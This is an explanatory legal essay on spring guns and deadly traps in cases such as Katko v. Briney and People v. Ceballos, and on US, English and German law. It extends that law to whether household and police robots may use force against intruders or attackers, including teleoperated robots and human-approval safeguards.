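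Katko pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20 and paid a $50 fine. He also sued the Brineys, for $60,000 according to Time magazine. A jury of local residents awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant. His medical bills and lost earnings came to less than $3,600, so most of the compensation must have been for pain and lasting disability.

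The Brineys appealed, arguing that the law let them use a spring gun in a dwelling or warehouse to keep out burglars and thieves. The Supreme Court of Iowa rejected the argument with one dissent. It held that the usual bar on deadly force to protect property applied, and that installing a machine does not widen the owner's rights. The trial judge had told the jury that a spring gun was justified only against someone who was committing a violent felony or a felony punishable by death, or who was endangering life. Breaking into the farmhouse was not a violent felony. The bar applied even though the Brineys had aimed the gun at the legs, because it covers serious injury as well as death.

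The court drew on many earlier American cases. One owner had buried two sticks of dynamite under a warehouse doorway, and another had hidden a gun in a petrol pump. A spring gun at a chilli stand had killed a boy. In Virginia, a spring gun had killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop. The court did not decide whether a burglar can collect punitive damages, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the question at trial.

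Justice Larson dissented. He did not object to a ban on deadly devices where no intruder threatens anyone's life, but he thought Iowa had never clearly adopted one. He also thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure an intruder or only to frighten one. Edward Briney had testified that he expected the shot to scare people and "didn't think it would go through quite that hard". Larson would have let owners of valuable property use spring guns meant to repel intruders without seriously injuring them, but would have held owners liable if they installed the guns carelessly. He found it intolerable for a burglar to profit from punitive damages.

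His second point is stronger than his first. Compensation makes up for an injury, but punitive damages would have left Katko better off for having broken in. Still, Edward never explained why a gun meant to frighten people needed a loaded shell and had to point at someone already inside. Whatever he intended, the gun would also have shot a firefighter who opened the same door.

Larson suggested that the legislature should settle the policy, and it later did. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or trap anywhere if it is meant for a person to set off and can seriously injure them. The prosecution does not have to prove that the owner wanted to injure anyone.

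### The pistol in the garage

In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California dealt with criminal liability for deadly traps. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, kept about $2,500 worth of property in it and sometimes slept there. After tools were stolen and someone later tried to force the garage doors, he wired a loaded .22 pistol to fire at the centre of the doors if one opened a few inches.

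Two days later, in the afternoon, two unarmed boys aged 15 and 16 came to the house while he was out. They looked through the windows and saw nobody. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled at the door, and the bullet hit him in the face. He testified that he had wanted musical equipment to sell so that he could repay a friend, but was not certain he would have stolen anything.

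A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. He argued on appeal that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home, so he could lawfully set a pistol to fire in his absence. The court unanimously rejected this argument. It refused to apply such a rule in criminal law at all because under it, as the commentary to the Model Penal Code put it, "liability depends upon fortuitous results".

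Ceballos's part was finished once he had connected the wire. Under his argument, he would have been innocent if an armed killer had then opened the door, but guilty if a neighbour's child had. Luck often affects how serious a crime is, as when a bullet misses, but here it would have decided whether there was a crime at all. People deciding whether to set a trap could not use such a rule to tell whether they were allowed to.

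The court added that Ceballos would have lost even under his own rule. Burglary in California included entering a shop intending to steal, and the judges thought it would be absurd if a store detective could kill to prevent that. The break-in endangered nobody because only the two boys were at the garage, and Ceballos might have realised this if he had been present.

### Two rules for the same trap

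Ceballos relied on the as-if-present rule, which lets a device do what its owner could lawfully have done in person at that moment. American tort law has long accepted this rule. A Connecticut court held in *State v. Moore* (1863) that setting a spring gun on one's own premises is not unlawful in itself, but that owners may not use one where they could not lawfully kill by hand. Section 85 of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law, takes the same approach.

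A person who is present can usually rely on a reasonable mistake, but the owner of a deadly device cannot, according to a comment in the second edition of the Restatement that the Supreme Court of California quotes. The owner is liable unless the intruder really did endanger the occupants' lives or had come to commit certain serious crimes.

The other approach is the device clause, a provision modelled on section 3.06(5) of the Model Penal Code that limits which protective devices may guard property. The version from the Hawaii State Legislature, in section 703-306(4), sets three conditions:

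- The device is "not designed to cause or known to create a substantial risk" of death or serious bodily injury.
- Using it is "reasonable under the circumstances, as the defendant believes them to be".
- It is "customarily used for such a purpose", or the owner takes reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it.

The first condition rules out a spring gun before anyone triggers it, whoever the intruder is. The other two apply to milder devices, such as spikes on a fence. An owner can check all three conditions on the day of installation, so whether the device is lawful does not depend on luck, which was the Californian court's concern.

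According to Hawaii's official commentary, the state had previously let a device do what its owner could lawfully have done in person, and the clause changed this by forbidding deadly devices "under any circumstances". The clause itself is slightly narrower, since it covers devices used to protect property and does not mention devices meant to protect people. The Tennessee Code's *Use of device to protect property* (1989) has the same three conditions and adds that they do not affect the law on using animals to guard property or people.

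Texas law shows how much the two rules can differ. Section 9.42 of the state's Penal Code, unusually, permits shooting some thieves at night. But section 9.44, the state's device clause, excludes devices designed to cause death or serious bodily injury or known to create a substantial risk of it, so a person who may lawfully shoot a thief cannot rely on that clause to set a spring gun. Under the as-if-present rule, the permission in section 9.42 might extend to the spring gun.

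### The case for traps

*Spring Guns*, a section of a treatise on criminal law, sets out the argument for allowing spring guns in homes. If the law lets residents use deadly force against an intruder, the means should not matter. A trap stops the intruder at the door, before a confrontation can begin, which may matter most to residents who are old, ill or untrained with weapons. The argument is strongest when residents are asleep at home, and it does not support the guns in the Brineys' farmhouse or Ceballos's empty garage.

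Richard Posner, an American law professor who later became a federal judge, offered a broader defence in 1971, while the Brineys' appeal was pending. He analysed the question in economic terms. A trap may be the only affordable protection for remote property, but it injures people, some of them innocent. Posner doubted that either banning all traps or generally allowing them would minimise the total cost to society. He wanted courts to consider the value and location of the property, the warning given, the deadliness of the device and the cost of other protection. He saw *Bird v Holbrook* as a conflict between two legitimate activities, growing tulips and keeping peafowl, and thought that requiring warnings could allow for both.

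Under this test, ten years of boards and signs that didn't work would count in the Brineys' favour, and the hidden gun and the cheap fruit jars would count against them. Posner was right that a single rule for every device would be crude, and the device clause leaves room for judgement about mild ones. For deadly traps, however, his test has the same defect as the as-if-present rule. A court would apply it only after the gun had gone off, so owners could not be sure before setting the gun whether they were allowed to.

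The public objected to the Katko verdict for simpler reasons. A thief had won $30,000 from the people he stole from, and they had to sell 80 of their 120 acres to pay him. Some of the anger came from a news agency's false report that the shooting took place in the Brineys' home. Iowa's legislature narrowly defeated a bill to authorise deadly force in defence of property. The bill was modelled on a recent Nebraska law, which a court there struck down in 1971 because of how it dealt with sentencing. Asked four years after the Katko decision what he would do differently, Edward Briney said he would have aimed the gun a few feet higher.

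### The reasons for the ban

Judges have given eight main reasons for refusing to allow deadly traps. Some depend on a trap's inability to perceive anything, so they may apply less well to a robot with cameras.

1. Life and limb are worth more than property. The Restatement passage on which the Supreme Court of Iowa relied adds that society, and not just the injured person, has an interest in protecting them.
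2. Owners cannot gain a right to injure people by using a machine. The US Supreme Court described the harm from a spring gun as "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it".
3. A trap injures whoever sets it off. The Supreme Court of California was concerned about children, firefighters and police officers.
4. A trap cannot adjust its force to what is needed. An owner who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, but a mechanical device is "without mercy or discretion".
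5. A trap gives the intruder no chance to stop or leave. A Louisiana court, which the Californian judges quoted, condemned such devices for killing "without the slightest warning".
6. A notice does not make a deadly trap lawful. Owners may not shoot a harmless trespasser who ignores a request to leave, so under the Restatement they cannot acquire that right by putting up a sign.
7. Private owners may not impose punishments that no court would. The Supreme Court of Connecticut objected that a spring gun kills for a mere trespass, without a jury or the involvement of "any intelligent being".
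8. Criminal liability should not depend on who happens to open the door. People need to know whether a trap is lawful when they set it.

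## Does the ban still hold for a machine that can see, warn and choose?

A spring gun fires when its wire is pulled, but a robot could look at the person in the doorway, tell them to leave, and wait to see whether they go before choosing what to do. Judges condemned deadly traps partly because the traps could not see whom they would harm, so a machine that can see might seem to escape the ban.

No court appears to have ruled on a robot built to use force on intruders. Lawyers who have written about the question tend to start from the farmhouse shotgun in *Katko v. Briney*, as Meyerowitz did when he discussed a patrol robot from Turing and Segway Robotics. In a demonstration video, a hooded man looks through the windows of a building, two of the robots roll up, and he runs away. The rule in *Katko* allows this because nobody gets hurt. It would restrict the robot only if the man stayed and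 the robot's next action could kill or maim him.

### What better perception changes

The Supreme Court of California objected that a deadly device has no discretion, whereas a person on the spot may realise that deadly force is unnecessary. An article the court cited, *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926), explains that such a person must judge whether the visitor has a right to be there, how much force the intrusion warrants and whether to give a warning first. A robot can attempt all of this, and it can stop partway through a movement. In Ceballos's garage, a robot with working cameras would probably have detected that the two teenagers were unarmed and that nobody was there for them to hurt, which would have counted against shooting.

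Better perception should reduce wrongful injuries, but it does not excuse the owner for those that remain, because under the Restatement the owner of a deadly device cannot rely on a reasonable mistake. If a robot mistook a torch for a gun, the owner would be liable even if most people would have made the same mistake.

The objection that traps give no warning applies least to a robot. Bohlen and Burns noted that immediately before using force, an owner must normally tell an intruder to stop, which no fence, trap or dog can do. A robot can speak at the right moment, repeat the warning in another language and watch whether the person turns round. Some intruders, such as those who are deaf or very drunk, may still not understand, and even a perfect warning does not expand the owner's rights.

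The danger to children, firefighters and police officers also shrinks if a robot can recognise them, though it would have to do so in smoke and darkness, and some officers wear plain clothes. Szymanski (2021), a US Army lawyer writing about remotely controlled robots for home defence, proposes in *“Gunba Control”* that the manufacturer switch off a registered robot while police search the house. This would protect officers without needing the robot to recognise anyone. It would work for planned visits, but would not protect a neighbour's child or a firefighter whose arrival nobody had time to announce.

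Perception helps least with the objection that liability depends on luck. Suppose two neighbours buy the same guard robot and choose the same settings. One robot stops a man with an axe, while the other mistakes a lost delivery driver for an attacker and fractures his skull. Under the as-if-present rule, only the second owner has acted unlawfully. Fewer errors would make such cases rarer, but owners still could not know, when they switch the robot on, whether they are committing a crime.

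### When only property is at stake

The judgement that life is worth more than property does not depend on how well a robot can see. Bohlen and Burns defended it partly on the ground that society needs its citizens as "fighting men and workers", a reason that is less convincing today. The Supreme Court of California simply referred to "the supreme value of human life". On either reasoning, a thief's life outweighs some musical equipment.

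In England and most American states, a robot that guards only property may not use deadly force, because a person on the spot may not use it for that purpose either. The Californian judges applied this rule even to homes. They acknowledged that the Restatement was more permissive about break-ins, but held that a burglary does not justify deadly force when no one but the burglar is present or appears to be. Even a robot that identified both boys perfectly and knew their intentions would not have given Ceballos the right to have them shot.

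Ceballos had also testified that he feared coming home one night to find a desperate thief inside. A robot could remove that danger by telling him to stay away until the police had come.

Germany and Texas allow more. German self-defence can cover even deadly force to protect property, unless the harm is grossly disproportionate to what is at stake. Texas Penal Code's *Deadly Force to Protect Property* permits deadly force against some thieves at night, and Spiller's *H.B. No. 3553*, a bill from 2025, proposed to drop the night-time limit. But Texas also requires the owner to reasonably believe either that the property cannot be protected or recovered "by any other means", or that milder force would expose someone to a substantial risk of death or serious injury. A robot that can follow the thief to a car and film the number plate makes the first belief harder to defend, because it gives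 the owner another way to get the goods back.

The dispute therefore covers only cases in which a person on the spot could lawfully use deadly force. The Supreme Court of California gave murder, maiming, rape and robbery as examples of crimes that endanger life or that the law presumes endanger life. For a household robot, the most likely case is a break-in while people are at home, perhaps asleep.

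### Is a robot a "device"?

In that situation the as-if-present rule might let the robot use deadly force where the device clause would not, so the legality of that force may depend largely on whether a robot is a "device".

The ban's wording suggests that a household robot is a "device", since that word easily covers a machine that an owner buys, sets up and leaves on guard. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) adopts a common description of robots as "mechanical objects" that sense the world, process what they sense and act on it, and it includes remotely steered drones. It also quotes scholars who doubt that "robot" has any good legal definition, but the clause does not use that word.

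The clause's purpose also suggests that the ban still applies to a robot that can see, warn and choose. Hawaii adopted the clause to replace the as-if-present rule, and letting a robot shoot anyone its owner could lawfully have shot would restore that rule. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-306* describes the permitted devices as ones that "may cause bodily discomfort or injury".

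But legislators arguably had blind machines in mind. Bohlen and Burns grouped fences, spring guns and watchdogs as "indiscriminating means" of protection, and contrasted them with an owner who acts in person or through a deputy. A robot that can judge force and give warnings might belong with the deputy. According to *Spring Guns*, advocates of spring guns described the gun as the resident's "agent", a word that suits a robot better than a spring gun.

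But Szymanski expects a government defending a ban on armed robots to point out that human guards hold licences and assess threats from training and experience. Robots may come to assess threats well, but they still cannot lose a licence or go to prison for a bad decision, so they would lack much of what keeps a human guard careful.

Comparing the robot to a dog helps the owner even less. Bohlen and Burns classed watchdogs as indiscriminating because a dog recognises only the most frequent visitors, and they thought some dogs were large and fierce enough to count as deadly force. English law also restricts how owners may use dogs. In *Cummings v. Granger* (Queen's Bench Division, 1975), an untrained Alsatian had savaged a trespasser in a breaker's yard, and one issue was whether it was reasonable to keep the dog there to protect property.

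A dog also has a temper of its own, while a robot's reactions come from its developer's training and its owner's settings. A closer parallel is a dog whose owner sets it on someone, which Hefendehl notes German law can treat as an attack by the owner. Tennessee's device clause expressly leaves the law on guard animals unchanged but contains no similar exception for machines that behave like them.

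The clause therefore probably covers robots, though not every household robot is an illegal trap. A machine strong enough to lift an adult out of bed could also break an arm, but nobody designed it to injure people. The same machine may become an illegal trap once its owner orders it to hit intruders on the head, so courts would have to examine the robot's instructions as well as its body.

Section 9.44 in Texas also fits robots awkwardly, because whether a device is reasonable depends on what the owner reasonably believes "when he installs the device". That test is easy to apply to a row of spikes, but a robot's behaviour can change with every software update or new order, and the section leaves open whether each change counts as a new installation.

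Hawaii's version also requires that a device be customary for the purpose or that the owner take reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it. According to Bohlen and Burns, barbed wire is so familiar that trespassers can expect it even in the dark. Few burglars expect a humanoid robot, so its owner would need to give notice of it. In *Robot Law*, a GE interview, the law professor Michael Froomkin suggests requiring lights or markings that show what a robot can do and banning weaponised robots.

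Hawaii's clause also leaves a gap for occupied homes. It concerns devices that protect property, so an owner could argue that it doesn't cover a robot guarding a sleeping family. The owner would then need the ordinary defence of protecting people, which in most American states depends on what the defender reasonably believed at the time. A sleeping owner has no belief about the particular intruder, and could offer only a belief formed when setting up the robot, that anyone who broke in at night would be dangerous. That belief would apply equally to a drunk neighbour who had come to the wrong door.

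### Defence arranged in advance

German lawyers call this problem *antizipierte Notwehr*, or self-defence arranged in advance. The usual examples are electric fences and guns that fire by themselves. Hefendehl first asks whether the owner has created a risk that the law disapproves of. An ordinary barbed-wire fence creates no such risk. With a less usual device, an intruder who recognised the danger, for instance from a clearly visible sign, and went in anyway may have accepted the risk. In that case, the owner has committed no offence that needs justifying.

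This comes close to Justice Holroyd's reasoning about the nut gatherer, and it is open to the same objection.

If the owner does need a justification, the attack must be present. It does not matter that nobody was attacking when the owner installed the device, as long as the device acts only once someone has unlawfully entered. The force must also be necessary, so the owner must set up the device to use no more force than is needed against each attack that can be expected. Hefendehl concludes that this calls for a series of defences, each stronger than the one before.

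A robot might pass this test, though a gun wired to a door hardly could. The robot could turn on the lights, speak, block the doorway and take hold of the intruder before doing anything more dangerous, and it could stop as soon as one of these worked. The test also reduces the problem of luck, because a court can examine the robot's settings and the attacks its owner should have expected, whoever came through the door. Since German law is more permissive about defending property, an owner whose robot hurt a burglar would probably have a better chance in court in Germany than in England or most American states.

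The standard is still demanding, because it applies to every attack the owner should expect. Hefendehl points out that the defence may be narrower against a child or someone who believes they are in the right, so the robot would have to allow for both. Most German lawyers also accept that self-defence justifies harm only to the attacker, so it would not cover harm to a guest who got in the way.

Christian Trentmann extended this debate to computers in *Digital antizipierte Notwehr* (2018), which uses a computer-controlled firing device to examine the problems of digital self-defence and who is liable for it. Trentmann's *Die digitale Selbstschussanlage* (2019) presents a take-home assignment on a digital firing device for beginners in criminal law. Computer control matters most to the requirement of graduated force, because software can hold back a stronger response until a weaker one has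 failed. Evidence is needed to establish whether a particular program does this reliably.

### A person at the controls

Teleoperation solves the problem of the sleeping owner, because a person sees the intruder and decides what to do. Bigda, writing as a law student in *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards*, compares the robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016 to an officer's handgun, because a person was guiding the robot. Bigda also argues that robots acting by themselves probably could not intervene in violent situations without new legislation, because a human must authorise any use of force.

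The comparison with a handgun is sound. The second argument is weaker, because Bigda cites no statute or case for it and "authorise" is vague. In a sense, the Brineys authorised the shot that hit Katko when they set the spring gun five weeks earlier.

Szymanski imagines Marion, a 76-year-old man who lives alone and owns an armed robot shaped like a robotic vacuum cleaner. When a stranger breaks in, Marion locks his bedroom door and calls the police, who are at least eight minutes away. The robot sends live video to his phone. Marion sees that the intruder has a knife and uses the robot to shoot and kill him. The design requires a passcode and a second press of the button for every round.

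Szymanski calls the ability to identify the target a "major distinction" from the gun in *Katko*. He thinks even the Brineys might have won if they had been in the building and had reasonably feared serious injury. *Katko* was a civil case, and California refuses to apply the as-if-present rule to crimes. That refusal should not count against Marion, because his guilt would depend on what he saw and decided, not on who happened to open a door.

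Marion was alone in a house with an armed intruder, so he had a good claim to defend himself. It is less clear whether he had to kill the man so soon. Someone confronted with a knife may have no time to give a warning. An operator at a distance is safer and has more time, and Marion, behind a locked door, could have used the robot's loudspeaker. German courts would expect him to try a warning first because he could still have fired if it failed. An American jury could ask whether the shot was necessary yet.

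Suppose Marion is in a hotel 200 miles away, watching the same man walk through an empty house. Marion can see and warn him just as well as before, but is Marion "present"? The Supreme Court of California explained that the words "were he present" in the as-if-present rule are a roundabout way of saying that people may do indirectly what they may do directly. They do not mean that one should imagine the owner physically there. Marion's location therefore matters only because it changes who is in danger, and nobody is in danger in an empty house.

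Hawaii's statute leads to the same result. It permits deadly force when milder resistance would be too dangerous, but the danger must be to "the actor or another person in the actor's presence", as the Hawaii State Legislature writes in the commentary. In the hotel, force could be necessary only to protect property. A shot might be the only way to save the television, but that does not justify deadly force. The same is true if the intruder starts smashing the robot, because the robot is also property.

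In an older Californian case, a café owner who suspected that burglars were coming hid inside after dark and shot one of them without warning, and a court held the killing justified. The Supreme Court of California distinguished that case from Ceballos's partly because nobody but the two boys had been at his garage. A teleoperator in another city may see as much as the café owner did, but is in no more danger than Ceballos was. Szymanski likewise wants buyers to learn that they may be liable if they fire at someone in an otherwise empty house.

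Force can still be necessary when the robot's owner is away but other people are at home. In another of Szymanski's examples, a parent who works nights uses the robot to defend sleeping children, who may be in danger even though the parent is safe. The children are hardly in the "presence" of a parent at work, but this should matter little in Hawaii, where the ordinary rules on defending people cover real danger to them anyway. In England, the parent would not get the extra leeway given to householders. A jury might also expect steadier judgement from someone in an office than from someone woken by breaking glass, although few parents would stay calm while watching a stranger approach a child's bedroom.

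In Texas, whether a killing over property is lawful might depend on whether someone was operating the robot remotely. One branch of the state's permission to shoot thieves does not require anyone to be in danger. The operator could try to rely on it if a court saw the robot as a weapon in the operator's hands, but if the court saw the robot as a device, section 9.44, which covers devices, would not justify the killing. An owner who goes to bed and leaves the robot to act on its own looks much more like someone who has set a device.

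## May a robot use force to stop an attack on a person?

Suppose the owner of a household robot has gone to bed, and a guest quarrels with the owner's brother, knocks him to the floor and starts choking him. The brother may use deadly force if nothing less will save him, and so may any person who comes to help. The robot is not a person, so it can lawfully intervene only if some person has a justification for what it does.

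### Whose justification would it be?

A robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, as Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) point out in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*. For the same reason, it has no right of its own to protect the brother. It doesn't need one, because a justification protects people from punishment or claims for damages, and courts do not try machines. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (Hörnle, 2024) calls criminal liability for robots a highly contested proposal. Any justification must therefore belong to the victim, someone steering the robot or the owner.

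The victim has the strongest claim to use the robot for defence. If the brother shouts "Pull him off me!" and the robot does, he is defending himself with a robot much as he might have with a chair. According to Hörnle, someone who commits a crime with a robot is using it as a tool, even if the robot has some intelligence, and the same should hold for someone who uses one lawfully. But the brother may not order more force than he could lawfully have used himself, so if he shouts "Hit him!" once he is free and the guest has backed away, he is ordering an assault.

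A teleoperator who sees the attack through the robot's cameras also has a good claim to defence of others. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, notes that a police officer steering a robot remotely can claim this defence, but not self-defence, because the officer is in no danger.

The question is harder when nobody gives the robot an order. The brother cannot speak, the owner is asleep, and the robot acts on a setting that the owner chose months ago. The owner could claim to have defended the brother through the robot, but the usual tests for that defence assume a defender who is awake and watching.

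### When no human saw the attack

The owner didn't know about the attack, so they had no belief about it that a court could call reasonable. The brother knew that the guest was choking him, but he didn't use the robot, and his knowledge may not count in the owner's favour. The robot's software may have calculated a 95% probability of assault, which could be useful evidence but is not a human belief.

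This leaves the owner's belief, when switching on the setting, that the robot would use force only against real attackers and no more than necessary. Good test results could make that belief reasonable. But it is a belief about a product, and the law of self-defence excuses mistakes mainly because frightened people have to act quickly, whereas the sleeping owner is not frightened. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, explains that American courts defer to police officers partly because human judgement is fallible in tense, fast-moving situations. Since machines feel no fear, Joh asks whether they should be allowed to use force in fewer circumstances than people.

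The law could justify the robot's force only if the guest was actually attacking and the force was necessary. The Restatement already takes a similar approach to deadly devices. This would be hard on an owner whose robot made a mistake that any bystander might have made, such as mistaking two friends' rehearsal of a fight scene for an attack. But the owner had months to test the robot or leave the setting off, and the injured friend had no say in whether it was used.

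### A decision made months earlier

A robot can meet the imminence requirement if it waits until an attack is happening or about to happen, and stops when the attack is over. Imminence depends on when force is used, not on when someone decided to use it, so the robot's code can be written months earlier. Someone who resolves in March to fight back if anyone ever attacks, and does so in June, is still acting against an imminent attack. German lawyers reason in a similar way about devices that an owner sets up in advance.

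To apply the test, the software must distinguish a bottle raised to hit someone from one raised in a toast, and notice when the guest lets go. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that robots might predict when violence is likely and behave accordingly. A robot could act on such a prediction by staying close or advising the brother to leave, but the prediction would not justify grabbing a guest who has only drunk and shouted.

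An owner who decides in advance loses some legal protection. Hörnle discusses self-driving cars that cannot avoid hitting someone. A driver who swerves to save their own life may have a defence based on strong fear, but that reasoning does not apply to a programmer, who is "not in acute distress". Hörnle is discussing excuses, not imminence, but the point is also relevant to the allowances that self-defence law makes for panic. English law does not expect people under attack to "weigh to a nicety" how much force they need, but someone choosing a robot's settings has time to consider it carefully.

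### Why necessity should bind a robot more tightly

Whether milder means would have stopped an attack depends on what the defender can do. A person who steps between an attacker and a victim may be stabbed, and the law does not require anyone to accept a stab wound to spare the attacker a broken wrist. A robot can stand in the way, take the blows and call the police at the same time. If the attacker breaks the robot's arm, the owner has to pay for the repair but can claim damages.

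A robot should therefore try some measures that would be too dangerous for a human helper. If it punched the guest merely to avoid damage to itself, it would injure a person to save property. Joh concludes that if the law treats police robots merely as property, it should not permit them to defend themselves against human attack, even on duty. *Regulating Police Robots* similarly argues that shooting at a police robot hardly justifies force against the shooter, though shooting at an officer may.

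If someone attacks a robot, its owner may still protect it like any other belonging, which in Hawaii normally means asking the person to stop before using moderate force. The robot itself could reasonably back away or pull its arm free. Joh also considers letting a police robot use proportionate, non-lethal force to avoid being destroyed, if a human authorises it.

The argument for letting a robot protect itself is better when someone else depends on it. In *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms*, Retter (2024) accepts that a rescue robot has no interest in its own survival, but argues that it should carry weapons because a disabled robot can't help the wounded. The same argument applies at home if an attacker tries to disable a robot to reach a child behind it, because force used to keep the robot working would then serve to protect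 the child.

Retter goes further and takes into account the soldiers whom the robot could rescue later. That reasoning comes from the Geneva Convention's protection of medical services and does not suit a home, because the chance that the robot will save somebody next year does not make force necessary today. Even on the battlefield, Retter wants the robot to be highly certain of an unlawful attack before using force, and to use lethal force only as a last resort.

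A court could also reasonably count the owner's choice of robot against them if it can punch an attacker but can't hold one by the wrist. A frail person who grabs a kitchen knife may have had nothing milder within reach, but this owner ruled out a milder option when buying the robot.

### What if waiting costs a life?

A victim can also die because a robot is too cautious. In the main scenario that Cooney and colleagues consider, the attacker and victim are pressed together, the blows are fast and deadly, and the victim cannot escape or find help. A robot can't stand between two people who are already grappling. In the kitchen, the brother could lose consciousness within seconds while the robot asks the guest to stop, sounds an alarm and waits for an answer.

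The law does not require a defender to try a mild measure first if its failure would leave no time for one that works, as the German blackmail case shows. The robot should accept risks to itself, but it need not risk the brother's life. It may start by pulling the guest's hands away, and if that fails, the owner has a good argument that more force was necessary.

A robot should have to be more certain before it uses more dangerous force. Sinclair suggests programming autonomous police robots with a bias towards inaction unless the situation meets every condition for force. That is sensible for a blow to the head, because a mistake could kill someone, but less so for pulling a man's hands off another man's throat, where a mistake would probably do little harm and hesitation could be fatal. Cooney and colleagues raise the risk that people may be slower to flee if they expect a robot to help,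 so a hesitant robot can be worse than none.

One proposal is that a robot might use force if it detects an ongoing or imminent threat that nothing milder can stop, is sufficiently confident in its abilities, and is likely to cause less harm than it would by doing nothing. The last condition is stricter than the law. If three men are trying to kill one, self-defence may justify seriously injuring all three, even if this causes more total harm than doing nothing. A robot that only added up injuries might therefore abandon a victim because there were too many attackers.

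### What police robots can carry and decide

The nearest precedent comes from the police. In Dallas in July 2016, Micah Johnson killed five officers and wounded nine other people, including two civilians. After negotiations failed, officers attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and detonated the charge, killing him. Joh describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force.

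A commentary from the Future of Life Institute (2016) argued a few days later that the killing met the usual standard, under which officers must reasonably believe that deadly force is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Johnson had shown he was willing to kill. The harder issue is whether the police could have waited, since the explosion came a little over two hours after his 45-minute gun battle with officers. The Dallas case offers little guidance on robots that choose to use force, because the machine could not make independent decisions.

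According to *Regulating Police Robots*, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker that same year. This may be a better model for a household robot, because taking a weapon away can end a threat without injuring anyone.

Scholars disagree about how much force future police robots should be able to use. Sinclair would allow a robot less force the more autonomous it is. A robot on patrol with a human partner could use deadly force if a human operator made that decision. An autonomous robot working with a human could use less-lethal weapons, such as a Taser, but should not have a firearm or be programmed to use deadly force.

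Joh is more cautious and supports a ban on police robots that can use a Taser or other weapon without a human decision, at least until there are policies on control, security and accountability. At least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where American police used Tasers, so a robot with a supposedly non-lethal weapon may still kill. This is a problem for Sinclair's rule, which depends on what a weapon is designed to do. The rule is even harder to apply to a humanoid, whose arm is designed to carry laundry but may be strong enough to break a skull.

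*Regulating Police Robots* makes a strong case for never arming police robots at all. In case lawmakers allow it anyway, it proposes much stricter standards than those for human officers:

- Operators, who are not in danger themselves, should have strong duties to calm the situation.
- Lawmakers might permit robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal.
- The weapon should stay locked until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that it complies with the rules.
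- An independent, public review should follow every use of force.

Human approval is not a complete safeguard. Joh warns that it may mean little if the person approving the force can't tell how the robot reached its recommendation. *Regulating Police Robots* adds that operators may use force more readily against someone they see on a screen, although several people deciding together from a safe place might be calmer.

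### What does not carry over to a private home

Police officers, unlike a robot's owner, may stop and question suspects and may use deadly force against a fleeing felon who poses a serious threat to the public. The owner's justification for defending the brother generally ends when the guest lets go and runs. If the robot is programmed like a police robot to pursue dangerous suspects, what began as lawful defence could therefore become a crime.

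Legal doctrines that make it harder to hold police officers liable do not protect private owners either. In the United States, for example, qualified immunity blocks many claims for damages against police unless the officer violated a clearly established right. Private owners also usually have no supervisor on duty at night, so a household robot with the weapon lock proposed for police robots would often fail to act in time.

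*Regulating Police Robots* distinguishes rules that limit officers from rules that give them extra freedom, which helps sort the remaining rules. The limits usually make as much sense for robots, because an unjustified detention is as harmful when a machine carries it out. The extra freedom is often unjustified for robots. For example, officers may pat down a suspect for weapons to protect themselves, but a robot doesn't need that protection. In a home, the limits of necessity and proportionality should apply fully to the robot, and being indoors should not by itself give it the leeway allowed to frightened householders.

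### Would people accept a robot defender?

Cooney and colleagues collected valid answers from 299 of the 304 people they surveyed in Japan and 249 of the 307 in the United States. Each participant watched eight animated videos, each eight seconds long, in which someone attacks a victim and a defender steps in. The defender was a human, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. Participants rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions on a seven-point scale.

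Average ratings fell below neutral only for the self-driving car in Japan. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid when each pushed the attacker away, but Americans showed no significant preference. When the attacker was using lethal force, participants in both countries accepted a robot that pushed or disarmed the attacker more readily than one that responded with lethal force. Americans were more accepting of the robot's lethal force than Japanese participants were, but gave lower ratings to pushing and disarming.

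The video's content mattered much more than the viewer's country of residence, with effect sizes of 0.170 and 0.007 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

These preferences fit the idea that a robot should use the mildest effective means, but in the videos the mild means worked. Viewers never had to choose between a gentle robot that might let the victim die and a violent one that would save them, which is the hardest choice in practice. The videos also made clear who the attacker was, and none showed a robot injuring the wrong person.

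Some of the difference between the countries may also come from who took part. More than two thirds of the Americans were men, compared with just under half of the Japanese participants. The researchers recruited the Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded nearly a fifth of the American responses but fewer than 2% of the Japanese ones.

Two earlier studies that Cooney and colleagues review suggest less enthusiasm. In one, people found it more acceptable for a human to fight back against abuse than for a robot. In the other, participants watched a large sentry robot use a strobe light at a security checkpoint, and preferred it in a military setting to a public one.

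### When may a person break the robot?

In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) discuss when people may use force against robots. They consider it obvious in most cases that people may do so to stop an actual physical attack by a robot. They concentrate on harder cases, including how hard you may shove an office robot that rolls over your foot.

A person can justify destroying a robot more easily than injuring a human attacker, because the robot is only property. The person must still reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, so Zhu and colleagues go too far when they warn that any perceived threat could justify destroying the robot. Someone who smashes a switched-off robot because humanoids frighten them should expect to pay for the damage. But few people know what an unfamiliar robot can do, so courts may accept mistakes about a robot that would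 seem unreasonable if made about a person.

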